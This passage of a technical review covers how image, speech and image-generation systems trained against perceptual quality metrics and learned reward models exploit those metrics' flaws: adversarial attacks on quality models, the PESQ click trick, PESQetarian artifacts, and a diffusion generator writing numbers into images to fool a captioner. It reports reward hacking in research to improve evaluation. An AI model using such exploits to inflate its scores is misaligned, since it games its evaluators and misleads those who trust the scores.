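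With 16 models and six bins, this gave 16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 pairs from 99,624 images. In one pair, both images had an SSIM score of 30 on a common 100-point scale, but their MS-SSIM scores were 78 and 13, and they differed drastically in quality. In another pair, both images had an MS-SSIM score of 30 and looked about equally good, but their SSIM scores were 53 and 13.

MS-SSIM did best overall. Models trained on ratings generally did poorly, although they had done extremely well on small databases. PSNR, which is MSE on a logarithmic scale, ranked above SSIM, the reverse of the 2008 result. The two tests probably exposed different errors, because the collection contained only images distorted by blur, noise or two kinds of compression, whereas the 2008 search could produce any image.

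A few well-chosen image pairs can separate models that look equal on a correlation test, because the models agree on most random pairs. Suppose model A orders 91% of pairs as viewers do and model B 89%. If both are right on 85% and both wrong on 5%, they disagree on the other 10%, with A right on 6% and B on 4%. Only about 100 of 1,000 random pairs then help decide which model is better, so a researcher can get the same information from 100 pairs on which the models disagree. Picking the widest disagreements saves further effort because viewers' answers are clearer. Ma and colleagues compared four models of photographic beauty over more than 170,000 photographs using 36 pairs and about ten minutes from each of 30 viewers.

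The size of the collection matters too. On a database of 896 images, the group method ranked the 16 models in nearly the same order as ordinary prediction error did, with rank correlations of 0.953 and 0.941 for its two summary scores. Its rankings on this database correlated less closely with its rankings on the large collection, at 0.618 and 0.726. The two collections also differ in content, but a larger one gives the search more chances to find a failure.

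Extreme pairs overstate how often a model fails. This is much less of a drawback when optimizing against the model than when grading existing images, because an optimizer also searches for rare failures.

### Eleven metrics as training targets

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, produced images by optimizing against the quality metrics themselves. They first ran an easy test on 17 metrics. Starting from random noise or a JPEG copy, a computer adjusted the pixels to improve the score against the original. A good metric should lead back to the original. The score improved every time, but many of the final pictures looked worse than the starting ones. Ding and colleagues explain that these metrics reduce a picture to features that many different pictures share, so an optimizer can reach a top score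 without restoring the original.

They then trained a separate network on each of 11 metrics for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging a picture fourfold, and compressing it to about 0.25 bits per pixel. All 44 networks started from ones already trained on mean absolute pixel error (MAE), one of the 11 metrics. Twenty-five people compared the results in 4,400 pairs.

MAE and MS-SSIM were the best targets for removing noise. LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images using the internal features of a neural network trained to recognize objects, were the best for the other three tasks. Many of the other metrics did worse than MAE, the simplest in the test. MS-SSIM never beat MAE by a statistically significant margin, although it predicts ratings far better.

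The table compares rating accuracy with performance on the optimized images. The first column is each metric's rank correlation with people's ratings in TID2013, a standard database of 3,000 distorted images. The other columns give the average share of viewers who agreed with the metric about which of two optimized images was better, where guessing would get 50%.

| Metric | TID2013 | Noise removal | Blur removal | Enlargement | Compression |
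|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | 51.8% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| FSIM | 0.851 | 52.2% | 49.0% | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 60.2% | 79.0% | 70.4% | 83.3% |
| GMSD | 0.823 | 41.7% | 45.4% | 46.9% | 56.7% |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| LPIPS | 0.670 | 65.7% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 83.4% |

An engineer choosing by TID2013 would have made a bad mistake by picking VSI and rejecting LPIPS. Images from the network trained on VSI appear in only 10 of every 55 pairs, so they can't account for VSI's whole failure. VSI, FSIM and GMSD all rely heavily on the strength of local edges, and networks trained on any of them produced ringing, a pattern of false ripples beside edges. Each of the three probably overrates ripples from networks trained on the other two, as well as those from the network trained on it.

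Another weakness of GMSD is that it measures how unevenly distortion is spread over the picture, so severe damage that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score. VIF, the feature that let VMAF reward extra contrast, produced pictures with too much contrast here too.

Ratings of more relevant images were a better guide, though not a reliable one. DISTS correlated best with viewers' ratings on eight of nine databases of restored or generated images. LPIPS was unremarkable on several of them but was nearly as good a training target. The same four researchers had developed DISTS, so an independent replication would be useful.

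LPIPS and DISTS did much worse in another setting. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained small networks to alter a picture before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score higher. They then asked 531 people to compare several altered pictures with ordinary JPEGs. LPIPS scored the altered version higher in 90.0% of cases, while people preferred it in 32.2%. The figures were 73.8% and 22.4% for DISTS, and 76.3% and 1.3% for VIF.

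One possible reason for the difference is that the pictures had different room for improvement. A blurred picture can be improved a lot, so a better score usually means a better picture. A network that is only allowed to alter a good picture before a fixed compressor can improve it much less, so more of any increase in score has to come from the metric's errors.

### Changes too small to see

Security researchers look for a change to an image that raises its score while staying invisible. They usually set a limit ε on how far any pixel value may move, often 8 levels out of 255. No-reference metrics are an easy target because they have no original to compare with. The simplest attack moves every value by the full limit in whichever direction raises the score:

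δ = ε × sign(∇f(x)),

where f is the metric and x the image.

A rough calculation shows why this works. A colour image of 512 by 384 pixels contains 589,824 values. Suppose changing any one by one level moves the score by 0.00001 points, up for some values and down for others. Random changes of 8 levels mostly cancel out and typically move the score by 8 × 0.00001 × √589,824, or about 0.06 points. In the attack, all the effects add up, moving the score by 8 × 0.00001 × 589,824, or about 47 points. Real metrics don't respond this evenly, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Some also hide the changes in textured areas.

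This kind of attack needs a new calculation for every image. *Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that uses a single noise pattern for all images. The attacker combines the metric's gradients over many images, keeping the directions they share, to make a pattern that raises the score of most pictures it is added to. A codec developer could add such a pattern to every frame with almost no extra computation.

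Hiding a metric's code offers some protection, because an attacker who can only submit images and see their scores needs nearly 10,000 tries per image. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by attacking other metrics whose workings are known. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, averages the gradients of several such metrics over these copies, and takes one step in the averaged direction. The averaging removes quirks of single metrics and keeps what they share, which is more likely to work on the hidden one. The paper reports that on two image databases, its attack transfers much better than earlier ones. It also proves a limit on the gap between the averaged gradient and the hidden metric's, but the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values, so for a photograph it may be too loose to guarantee much.

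Quality metrics differ in how well they resist attack. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, ran several kinds of attack against 15 metrics and found some highly resistant. Their benchmark accepts new metrics, so developers can check robustness as well as correlation with human ratings.

### The price of a defence

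Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. This is harder for quality models than for object recognition. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but it may deserve a slightly lower rating, and nobody has rated it. To get around this, *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) leaves half of each training batch untouched and penalizes the model if it scores an attacked image above the clean image that people rated just higher, or below the one they rated just lower.

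They tested three full-reference metrics, including their own BiRQA, on attacks they had not used in training. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks. The figures are rank correlations with people's ratings.

| Metric | No attack | One-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.239 |
| LPIPS, defended | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.532 |
| TOPIQ | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.269 |
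| TOPIQ, defended | 0.911 | 0.847 | 0.576 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.350 |
| BiRQA, defended | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.597 |

The defence reduces ordinary accuracy by 0.013 to 0.033, a small loss for the protection it gives. Plain adversarial training reduced BiRQA's accuracy by 0.052 and barely helped against AutoAttack. Even so, a correlation of 0.6 under attack is far below 0.94. Gushchin and colleagues also prove a bound on the defended model's error, but it covers only the attacked images in a training batch, not every change an attacker might try.

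Meleshin and colleagues instead changed the network, inserting a layer that can't enlarge the difference between two inputs. In a no-reference metric, this lowered the correlation with ratings only from 0.926 to 0.923, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.855. But attacks still raised the score by about 70% as much as before, whereas after adversarial training they lowered it on average. The new layer did better than adversarial training on the paper's other measure of robustness.

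Other defences, such as median smoothing, offer a guarantee. In median smoothing, the metric scores many copies of an image with random noise added, and the median is the final score. A small change to the image shifts the spread of noisy scores only slightly, so it can't move the median far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the total size of the change (the square root of its summed squares) is at most ε, the new median lies between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the original noisy scores. When ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

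But the noise also hides the defects the metric should detect. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) found that when three no-reference metrics were smoothed this way, their average correlation with ratings was 0.66 at the lightest noise tested and about zero at the heaviest. Removing the noise before scoring raised these correlations to as much as 0.86 and 0.70. The paper's own method adds noise to the network's internal features instead of the picture, and its correlation stayed at 0.91 throughout.

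That comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The same σ means different things in pixels and in features, so equal noise doesn't imply equal protection. Shumitskaya and colleagues also assume that the features respond linearly when they convert feature noise into a permitted change in the picture. This is only approximately true, so the guarantee is approximate too. Computing the guarantee takes about 7 seconds per small image, compared with 33 milliseconds for the smoothed score alone.

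### Crafted noise and ordinary training

Gushchin and colleagues cite the experiment by Ding and colleagues as evidence that training on a vulnerable metric can degrade pictures, but the link is weaker than this suggests. LPIPS nearly collapses under AutoAttack, yet it was one of the two best training targets for three of the four tasks, so sensitivity to crafted noise alone does not determine how well a metric works in training.

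An attack on a single image can set each pixel separately, while a restoration network has to use the same weights for every picture. Many of the changes that raise one picture's score may therefore be too specific to that picture for the network to learn. The single noise pattern that works on most pictures is closer to what training could find, and the preprocessing networks are closer still. Those networks show that an ordinary optimizer can exploit LPIPS after all when the task allows it.

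Unlike training, attacks also exclude visible damage by design. Ding and colleagues point out that most adversarial examples are invisible changes that alter a model's answer, whereas their networks made large, ugly changes that the metric failed to penalize. A metric could pass every small-noise test and still miss large, visible damage, as GMSD does when the damage is uniform. The guarantees don't prevent this, because they cover only images almost identical to the one being scored, and a network trained for thousands of steps can produce images far outside that range.

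## Speech cleaning trained on a predicted listening score

Speech enhancement removes noise from a recorded voice, for example on a phone call from a busy street. Researchers have trained speech enhancement networks on quality scores and then played the results to listeners, so their experiments can reveal the large failures that small-noise attacks miss.

A typical enhancement network receives a spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the sound's strength at each moment and frequency. It returns either a cleaned spectrogram or a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that turns down the cells where noise dominates. To train the network, researchers add noise to clean recordings and penalize the difference between the network's output and the original, often with mean squared error (MSE). But MSE counts all errors of the same size equally, while people hear some errors much more easily than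 others. Many researchers have therefore tried to train on a score that predicts listeners' ratings.

### PESQ, its copy and its imitators

They usually choose PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a full-reference metric that the ITU standardized in 2001 for testing telephone networks and speech codecs. PESQ first brings the processed recording and the original to the same level and lines them up in time. It then converts both to an estimate of what the ear perceives, adds up the differences over time and frequency, and turns the total into a score from −0.5 to 4.5. The ITU later published a formula, fitted to a large collection of ratings, that maps this score to the MOS scale.

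ITU's *TSB Circular 141* (2023) explains that PESQ was designed for traditional narrowband telephone calls. It is unreliable for internet calls, where software stretches the sound in time, fills in lost packets and adjusts the volume. The ITU deleted the standard in January 2024 and now refers users to POLQA, a successor it first approved in 2011. Enhancement researchers have mostly kept using PESQ to rank their systems.

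The original PESQ calculation doesn't provide the gradients that training needs. One solution is torch-pesq, a reimplementation that does. It leaves out time alignment, because an enhancement network's output is already aligned, and simplifies level alignment.

The other solution is to train a second network to predict PESQ scores and use that network's gradients. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained such a network, called Quality-Net, froze it, and tuned an enhancer to raise the score it predicted. True PESQ rose for the first few updates, then fell while Quality-Net's prediction kept rising, because the enhancer had begun to produce speech unlike anything in Quality-Net's training data. After brief tuning, fifteen listeners clearly preferred the enhancer to one trained on MSE alone.

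Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, dealt with the frozen imitator's errors by retraining it as the enhancer changed. In each round, the enhancer G cleans some noisy recordings x, and the PESQ software scores the results against the clean originals y. The imitator D then learns to minimize

L_D = E[(D(y, y) − 1)² + (D(G(x), y) − Q(G(x), y))²],

where E is the average over recordings and Q is PESQ rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first term trains D to give a perfect score to a clean recording compared with itself, and the second trains D to match PESQ on the enhancer's latest output. Next, with D held fixed, the enhancer learns to minimize

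L_G = E[(D(G(x), y) − 1)²].

MetricGAN gets new labels for the optimizer's current output, as does Q+, the streaming system that collects new ratings after each round. But MetricGAN's labels come from PESQ instead of people, so more rounds can reduce the imitator's errors in predicting PESQ scores but can't correct scores that differ from listeners' ratings.

Listeners in a 15-person test preferred MetricGAN's speech to speech from the same network trained on ordinary spectrogram error. The organizers of a noise-suppression challenge also collected ratings of a system tuned this way. *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing* (2020) reports a MOS of 3.21 for that system, 3.03 for the challenge's baseline and 3.01 for the noisy input. The baseline was a different network, so the comparison doesn't show how much the PESQ tuning contributed.

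*MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) improved the imitation by also training D on outputs from earlier rounds. The enhancer reached a PESQ of 2.82 without these old outputs and 3.05 with a fifth of them in each round. Between the same two versions, CBAK, a formula that predicts how listeners rate the remaining background noise, fell from 3.38 to 3.15. Fu and colleagues suggest that CBAK is low because their mask never goes below 0.05, which always leaves a little noise. But that probably doesn't explain the drop, since the versions compared appear to share that floor.

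### A network trained only on PESQ

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same network design twice, once on MSE and once on torch-pesq alone. They tested both on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of noisy speech. SI-SDR in the table is the strength of the clean speech relative to everything else in the output, in decibels, ignoring overall volume. DNSMOS is a neural network fitted to listeners' ratings, and the last column gives the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong.

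| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | DNSMOS | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on MSE | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ (PESQetarian) | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian would have counted as state of the art by PESQ alone. Ten audio experts then rated ten recordings from each source on a scale from 0 to 100, without knowing the source. They rated the PESQetarian lowest, below the unprocessed noisy speech, probably because it adds high-pitched artifacts. Most of the words were still recognizable, since the speech recognizer made about as many mistakes on its output as on the noisy input.

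POLQA would have exposed this failure without any listeners. De Oliveira and colleagues could compute it for only 56% of the files, because it requires at least three seconds of active speech, but the PESQetarian's score is far too low for the missing files to matter much.

These results seem to contradict the 2019 listening tests, where training on PESQ helped. The results probably differ because Fu and colleagues' enhancers returned masks between 0 and 1, which can turn down parts of a recording but can't add a new sound. They chose a mask in the Quality-Net experiment for this reason. The Hamburg network produces the whole spectrogram, so it can add a whistle wherever PESQ fails to penalize one. For a similar reason, retraining an image codec's decoder on VMAF NEG did more damage than retraining its encoder. The Hamburg researchers also trained for up to 200 passes through the data, while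 Quality-Net's gradients were useful for only a few updates.

### One loud sample

To find more weaknesses, de Oliveira and colleagues trained another network to raise PESQ while lowering SI-SDR. This rewarded the network for distorting the speech as much as possible while keeping a good PESQ score. It learned to put an extremely loud click at the start of each recording.

The researchers then tested the click without the network. They replaced the first sample of each noisy test file with the value 666 and left the rest of the file, at 16,000 samples per second, unchanged. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

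The trick depends on how PESQ matches the levels of the two recordings. It estimates each recording's power from the sum of its squared samples. Suppose a three-second file has 48,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05, on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Their squares sum to 48,000 × 0.05² = 120. Changing one sample to 666 adds 666² = 443,556, which makes the estimated power about 3,700 times too high. PESQ then turns the recording down by a factor of √3,700, or about 61. The real software filters the sound first, so its figures would differ, but the error has the same cause. With the level this wrong, PESQ severely underestimates how much the recording differs from the original.

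PESQ removes the click, which should count as a huge difference, before it compares the recordings. It divides them into short overlapping stretches and multiplies each stretch by a window, a curve that rises smoothly from zero and falls back again. The window is exactly zero at the first sample, where the click is. The ITU's guide to PESQ recommends at least half a second of silence at each end of a recording. A recording that starts with a click doesn't follow this advice, but the software still returns a score.

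The researchers patched torch-pesq to estimate power by multiplying the 85th percentile of the squared samples by the number of samples, instead of adding up all the squared samples. One extreme value among 48,000 hardly moves the 85th percentile, so the click stops working. On the test set, the patched copy still had a correlation of 0.973 with ordinary PESQ.

Fixing one exploit left others, as with the repair of VMAF. The PESQetarian's high-pitched artifacts don't depend on the click, and the researchers don't propose a fix for them. The patch also applies only to the copy of PESQ used in training. Benchmarks use ordinary PESQ, where the click still raises the score.

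In a final experiment, they adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings directly, keeping both ends fixed to rule out the click. After 25,000 steps, the copy's score had risen from 1.89 to 4.40 and real PESQ from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA had fallen from 3.46 to 2.73. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually started to fall while the copy's score kept rising. The optimizer had first exploited PESQ's errors in measuring speech quality and then the copy's errors in predicting PESQ.

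### PESQ as one part of the loss

Few developers train on PESQ alone. The torch-pesq developers report that this works badly and recommend adding SI-SDR. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested two published systems that use PESQ as one of several loss terms.

One of them, SB-SGMSE+, uses torch-pesq. The researchers compared versions with no PESQ term, a medium-weight term and a high-weight term. The familiar data in the table are test recordings from VoiceBank-DEMAND, which also supplied the training data. The unfamiliar data come from EARS-WHAM, a harder collection.

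| Weight on PESQ | PESQ, familiar | PESQ, unfamiliar | POLQA, familiar | POLQA, unfamiliar | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 4.32 | 2.98 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 2.26 | 4.40 | 3.13 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 2.32 | 4.22 | 2.77 | 0.095 |

The last column comes from twelve audio experts, who listened to pairs of recordings in a soundproof booth and chose the better one. A Bradley–Terry model, the logistic counterpart of Thurstone's, turns their choices into a strength for each version. If two versions have strengths a and b, the chance that a listener prefers the first is a/(a + b). The version without PESQ therefore has a 59% chance of being preferred to the medium version and an 85% chance of being preferred to the high one.

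The strengths combine both collections, but the results differed between them. On familiar data, listeners chose the medium version about as often as the version without PESQ, so a moderate weight did little harm there. On unfamiliar data, the win rate of the version without PESQ was about 15 percentage points higher than that of the medium version. PESQ scores did not reveal this gap, because they rose with the weight on both collections. Even POLQA, which had easily detected the PESQetarian, scored the medium version slightly higher on unfamiliar speech.

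The other system, SEMamba, uses an imitator in the style of MetricGAN. Adding the imitator's term to training raised PESQ, the score the term was meant to improve, from 3.35 to 3.42 on familiar data but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on unfamiliar data. The imitator had learned only from VoiceBank-DEMAND. Its average prediction was within 0.1 points of real PESQ on familiar speech but about 0.4 points too low on the unfamiliar collection.

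Listeners again showed little preference on familiar data and a clearer one on unfamiliar data. Across both collections, they preferred SEMamba without the imitator (p = 0.030). The test treats every choice as independent, but the same twelve people each made many choices, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than it looks. Still, the result agrees with the one for SB-SGMSE+, which has a different network and uses PESQ in a different way.

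Developers often support a gain in PESQ by reporting three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, which predict listeners' ratings of the speech, the background and the overall quality. Each is a weighted sum of several measures, including PESQ, with weights fitted to ratings. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59.2% of the variance in CSIG, 69.0% in CBAK and 91.1% in COVL.

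Reporting COVL next to PESQ therefore adds very little information. The exact shares depend on the recordings and systems in the calculation, but 91.1% is high enough that this would hold even if they varied considerably. In SB-SGMSE+, going from no PESQ term to the high weight raised PESQ by 0.82 points on familiar data and COVL by 0.80, so the two measures appeared to agree. But SI-SDR fell from 19.4 to 7.7 dB, and listeners liked the result much less.

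### Neural predictors that need no original

PESQ needs a clean original, which doesn't exist for a real call from a noisy street or for newly synthesized speech. Neural MOS predictors rate a recording without one. DNSMOS was trained on ratings of noise-suppression software, and UTMOS mostly on ratings of synthetic speech. Both have become common training rewards. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a speech synthesizer trained with UTMOS as its reward model, and *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one trained with a reward that combines DNSMOS, word errors and similarity to the speaker's voice.

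*Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* (Close, Hain and Goetze, 2024) describes an early example from CHiME-7, a speech enhancement competition. The organizers ranked the entries by DNSMOS, then sent some of them to a listening test. The entry with the best DNSMOS had used a form of MetricGAN to optimize that score, but listeners rated it lowest of the entries they heard.

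Close and colleagues reproduced the problem with their own predictor, which gave clean recordings an average score of 0.67 out of 1. They trained enhancers on a mixture of spectrogram error and the predictor's score. When they used the predictor's score alone, the enhancer's output scored 0.88, far above clean speech, but was meaningless sound. Giving spectrogram error 10% of the weight restored recognizable speech and raised PESQ from 1.43 to 2.37.

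The mixtures added a short, speech-like sound in the first half second of a recording, where the speaker is usually silent, and it grew more prominent as the predictor's weight rose. Close and colleagues think the predictor had learned to associate such a sound with high quality. Sixteen listeners apparently noticed it but judged it as background noise. They rated only three recordings for each setting, so their ratings are weak evidence of which mixture was best.

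### Raising four predictions at once

An obvious remedy is to use several predictors, assuming they won't all make the same mistake. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, tested this with recordings from seven systems in the URGENT 2026 enhancement challenge. Without changing the systems, they used gradient descent to add a small signal to each finished recording. The optimization raised the average score from the challenge's four predictors and penalized changing the recording too much.

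All four scores rose for every system. For one leading entry, the stronger setting raised DNSMOS from 2.96 to 3.67, UTMOS from 2.30 to 2.79 and another predictor, SCOREQ, from 3.24 to 3.54. The fourth predictor, NISQA, rose from 3.11 to 5.10, which is higher than the best rating a listener can give. Distill-MOS, which was not optimized, barely changed.

Eleven listeners then compared original and altered recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the altered versions of this entry 1.2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 2.6. The same listeners rated two competing systems 8.5 points apart, so the test could detect a difference in quality. The test used only ten recordings, but that is enough to rule out an improvement close to the one the predictors implied.

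The alteration would have moved the challenge's baseline system from 13th to 6th place on that test set, and the top six systems advanced to the listening test. Optimizing DNSMOS alone didn't improve its rank, because the other predictors' scores fell. Averaging several predictors therefore protects against someone who optimizes one of them, but not someone who optimizes them all. Ochiai and colleagues recommend that organizers keep the ranking predictors secret and base final decisions on listening tests.

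### Patching a neural predictor

Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, compared predictors under the same attack. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that makes small changes to a recording's compressed form. They counted an attack as successful if the predicted score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure got worse. The attack succeeded on 90% of recordings with NISQA, 21% with a predictor called SSL-MOS, 14% with DNSMOS and 6% with UTMOS. They ran no listening test, but other measures suggested that the changes made to attack SSL-MOS were barely audible.

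The researchers then patched SSL-MOS by training it to score successful attacks below the unaltered recordings. After two rounds, new attacks of the same kind succeeded on 1.7% of recordings instead of 22.6%. But attacks through a different codec became more successful, and attacks that used the predictor's gradients still worked almost every time. Training on random changes, without an attacker, protected the predictor just as well. The patches also made SSL-MOS less accurate on unfamiliar data, where its average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.731 to 0.637 after three rounds.

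They found that five attackers that differed only in their random starting values had success rates between 0% and 38% against the same patched predictor. A developer who tested any patch of this kind against one attacker and saw the attack fail could easily conclude, wrongly, that the patch had worked.

Patched predictors made better rewards for an enhancer. Training on the original SSL-MOS lowered PESQ by 0.23, while training on the patched version lowered it by 0.03. PESQ is a useful check because neither enhancer was trained to raise it. But SI-SDR fell by about 6 dB with either reward, so the patched version was probably still unsafe.

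### Where listeners heard an improvement

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, tuned an enhancer called UniSE with four rewards: DNSMOS, UTMOS, the accuracy of a speech recognizer's transcript, and the sum of all three. Twenty-one people compared pairs of results. They preferred the version trained on the sum to the untuned one 71.4% of the time, while the version trained only on DNSMOS won 33.3%.

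The gain is plausible but less certain than these percentages make it seem. Each person made ten comparisons, and there were ten possible pairs of versions, so each pair was compared only 21 times on average. If the 71.4% stands for 15 wins out of 21, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The version trained only on transcripts ranked a close second overall, so listeners may have been responding as much to clearer words as to anything the MOS predictors contributed.

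Synthetic speech is already good, so it has less room for improvement. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to tune a modern synthesizer with one reward at a time. Thirty people then compared pairs of the results. The table shows their choices as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, along with scores from the original UTMOS, which none of the rewards used.

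| Reward | UTMOS | Listeners' Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.51 | 2098 ± 101 |
| SCOREQ | 1.26 | 1675 ± 115 |
| UTMOSv2 | 4.30 | 1915 ± 109 |
| DNSMOS | 4.41 | 2010 ± 98 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.48 | 2115 ± 94 |
| Transcript accuracy, Distill-MOS and UTMOSv2 | 4.56 | 2125 ± 95 |

When SCOREQ was the reward, the SCOREQ score rose almost to the maximum while the speech degenerated into padding. A penalty for moving away from the original synthesizer, a standard precaution in this kind of training, didn't prevent the collapse. The mixed reward avoided it but only matched the untuned synthesizer. Asonitis and colleagues had left out of the mix the rewards that led to collapse when used alone, so the result doesn't show that mixing makes a bad reward safe.

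SCOREQ was the most accurate predictor on an older collection of synthetic speech with audible defects, where it picked the listeners' favourite in 90.9% of pairs. On clean speech from four commercial systems, its accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing, and the best predictor reached only 52.8%. Individual listeners agreed with a clear majority 76.4% of the time on the same clean speech, so people shared some preferences that the predictors missed. A reward that can't predict which of two clean recordings people prefer can do little to improve a synthesizer that is already good.

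*Transcript-Supervised Post-Training of Generative Speech Enhancement on Real Recordings* (Richter, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how strongly to optimize, although its reward isn't a MOS predictor. The reward favored speech that a recognizer could transcribe correctly. Listeners recruited online compared enhancers tuned at three reward strengths with the untuned enhancer, on a scale where 0 means no difference. They slightly preferred the weakest setting, by 0.165 points, and their ratings showed no significant difference at the default. At the strongest setting, they preferred the untuned enhancer by 0.538 points.

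Richter and colleagues had chosen the default for the quality of its transcripts, and it raised word accuracy from 77.0% to 82.1%. The NISQA score also rose, from 3.59 to 3.80, but listeners heard no significant improvement.

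## Image generators trained on predicted human preference

A text-to-image generator, like a speech synthesizer, has no original to match, because many different pictures would be good answers to a prompt such as "a wolf". Developers therefore tune generators on no-reference scores fitted to people's opinions of pictures.

### From ratings to choices

The simplest of these scores in wide use is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit group that builds open image data sets. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains that it predicts how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Its ratings cover AI-generated images, logos and about 250,000 photographs from a photo contest site. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, first turns each image x into a list of numbers e(x), called an embedding. The predictor is then just a linear regression:

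score(x) = w · e(x) + b.

The LAION team also tried larger networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better. They kept the linear model because the web images it ranked highest looked best to them. Their comparison was a rough version of Duanmu's best-case validation, with the developers as the viewers. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, then trained its first version on images that scored at least 5. The generator had therefore learned from images selected for their predicted ratings before anyone optimized it for the score.

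The predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so a beautiful frog scores well even if the user asked for a wolf. Later models take both the prompt and the picture, and are trained on people's choices between pictures. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes how the data for two of them were collected. For Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), annotators chose between two images made from the same prompt and were told to consider how well the images matched it. PickScore's data come from a web app in which people generated pairs of images and chose between them. A third model, ImageReward, was trained on annotators' rankings of several images for the same prompt.

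In all of these tests people judged individual pictures. Nobody asked them whether twenty pictures of a wolf were different enough from one another.

### Two ways to train on the score

A diffusion model starts from random noise x_T and removes some of it at each of T steps, guided by the prompt c, until it reaches a finished picture x₀. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each step as an action by a policy. Their method, DDPO, draws each slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution whose mean the network predicts. The score r arrives only at the end, and every step gets the same credit:

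∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ].

This makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely, much as Pensieve's update does for bitrate choices. In practice, the researchers measure each score relative to the usual score for its prompt. DDPO needs only the score's value, so it works with any scorer.

Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, also uses the scorer's gradient. Once the starting noise is fixed, the finished picture is a function of the generator's parameters θ, so the chain rule gives

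∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂x₀) × (∂x₀/∂θ).

DRaFT trains an image generator using the gradient of the score, which is the product of each pixel's effect on the score and each parameter's effect on the pixels. Attacks on quality metrics also use each pixel's effect on the score. The gradients exploded when passed back through all 50 sampling steps, and using only the last step worked much better. DRaFT raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

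### What over-optimization looked like in 2023

Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion on the LAION score with 45 animal names as prompts. Its naturalistic pictures turned into artistic drawings, which makes sense because the highest-rated images in the predictor's data are mostly artwork. Clark and colleagues ran the same task with DRaFT. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring image again and again. (They also report that the aesthetic results in the DDPO paper came from a faulty implementation, so its published scores for this task aren't reliable.)

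The predictor applies the same weights w to a picture of a wolf as to one of a frog, so training moves both in the same direction in CLIP's embedding space. This helps explain why one style spread to every prompt. But scorers that also receive the prompt had a similar effect. HPSv2 led to more colourful and less photographic pictures, and a generator tuned on several scores sometimes added rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

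An image generator trained with DDPO also exploited a reward that was not fitted to human ratings. LLaVA, a model that describes images, captioned each picture, and the reward was the caption's similarity to the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". This exploit is unusually easy to understand because LLaVA read the lettering instead of counting the turtles.

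Tuning Stable Diffusion on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score also made it follow some prompts better. When prompted for a raccoon washing dishes, it almost always drew one, up from less than half the time before tuning.

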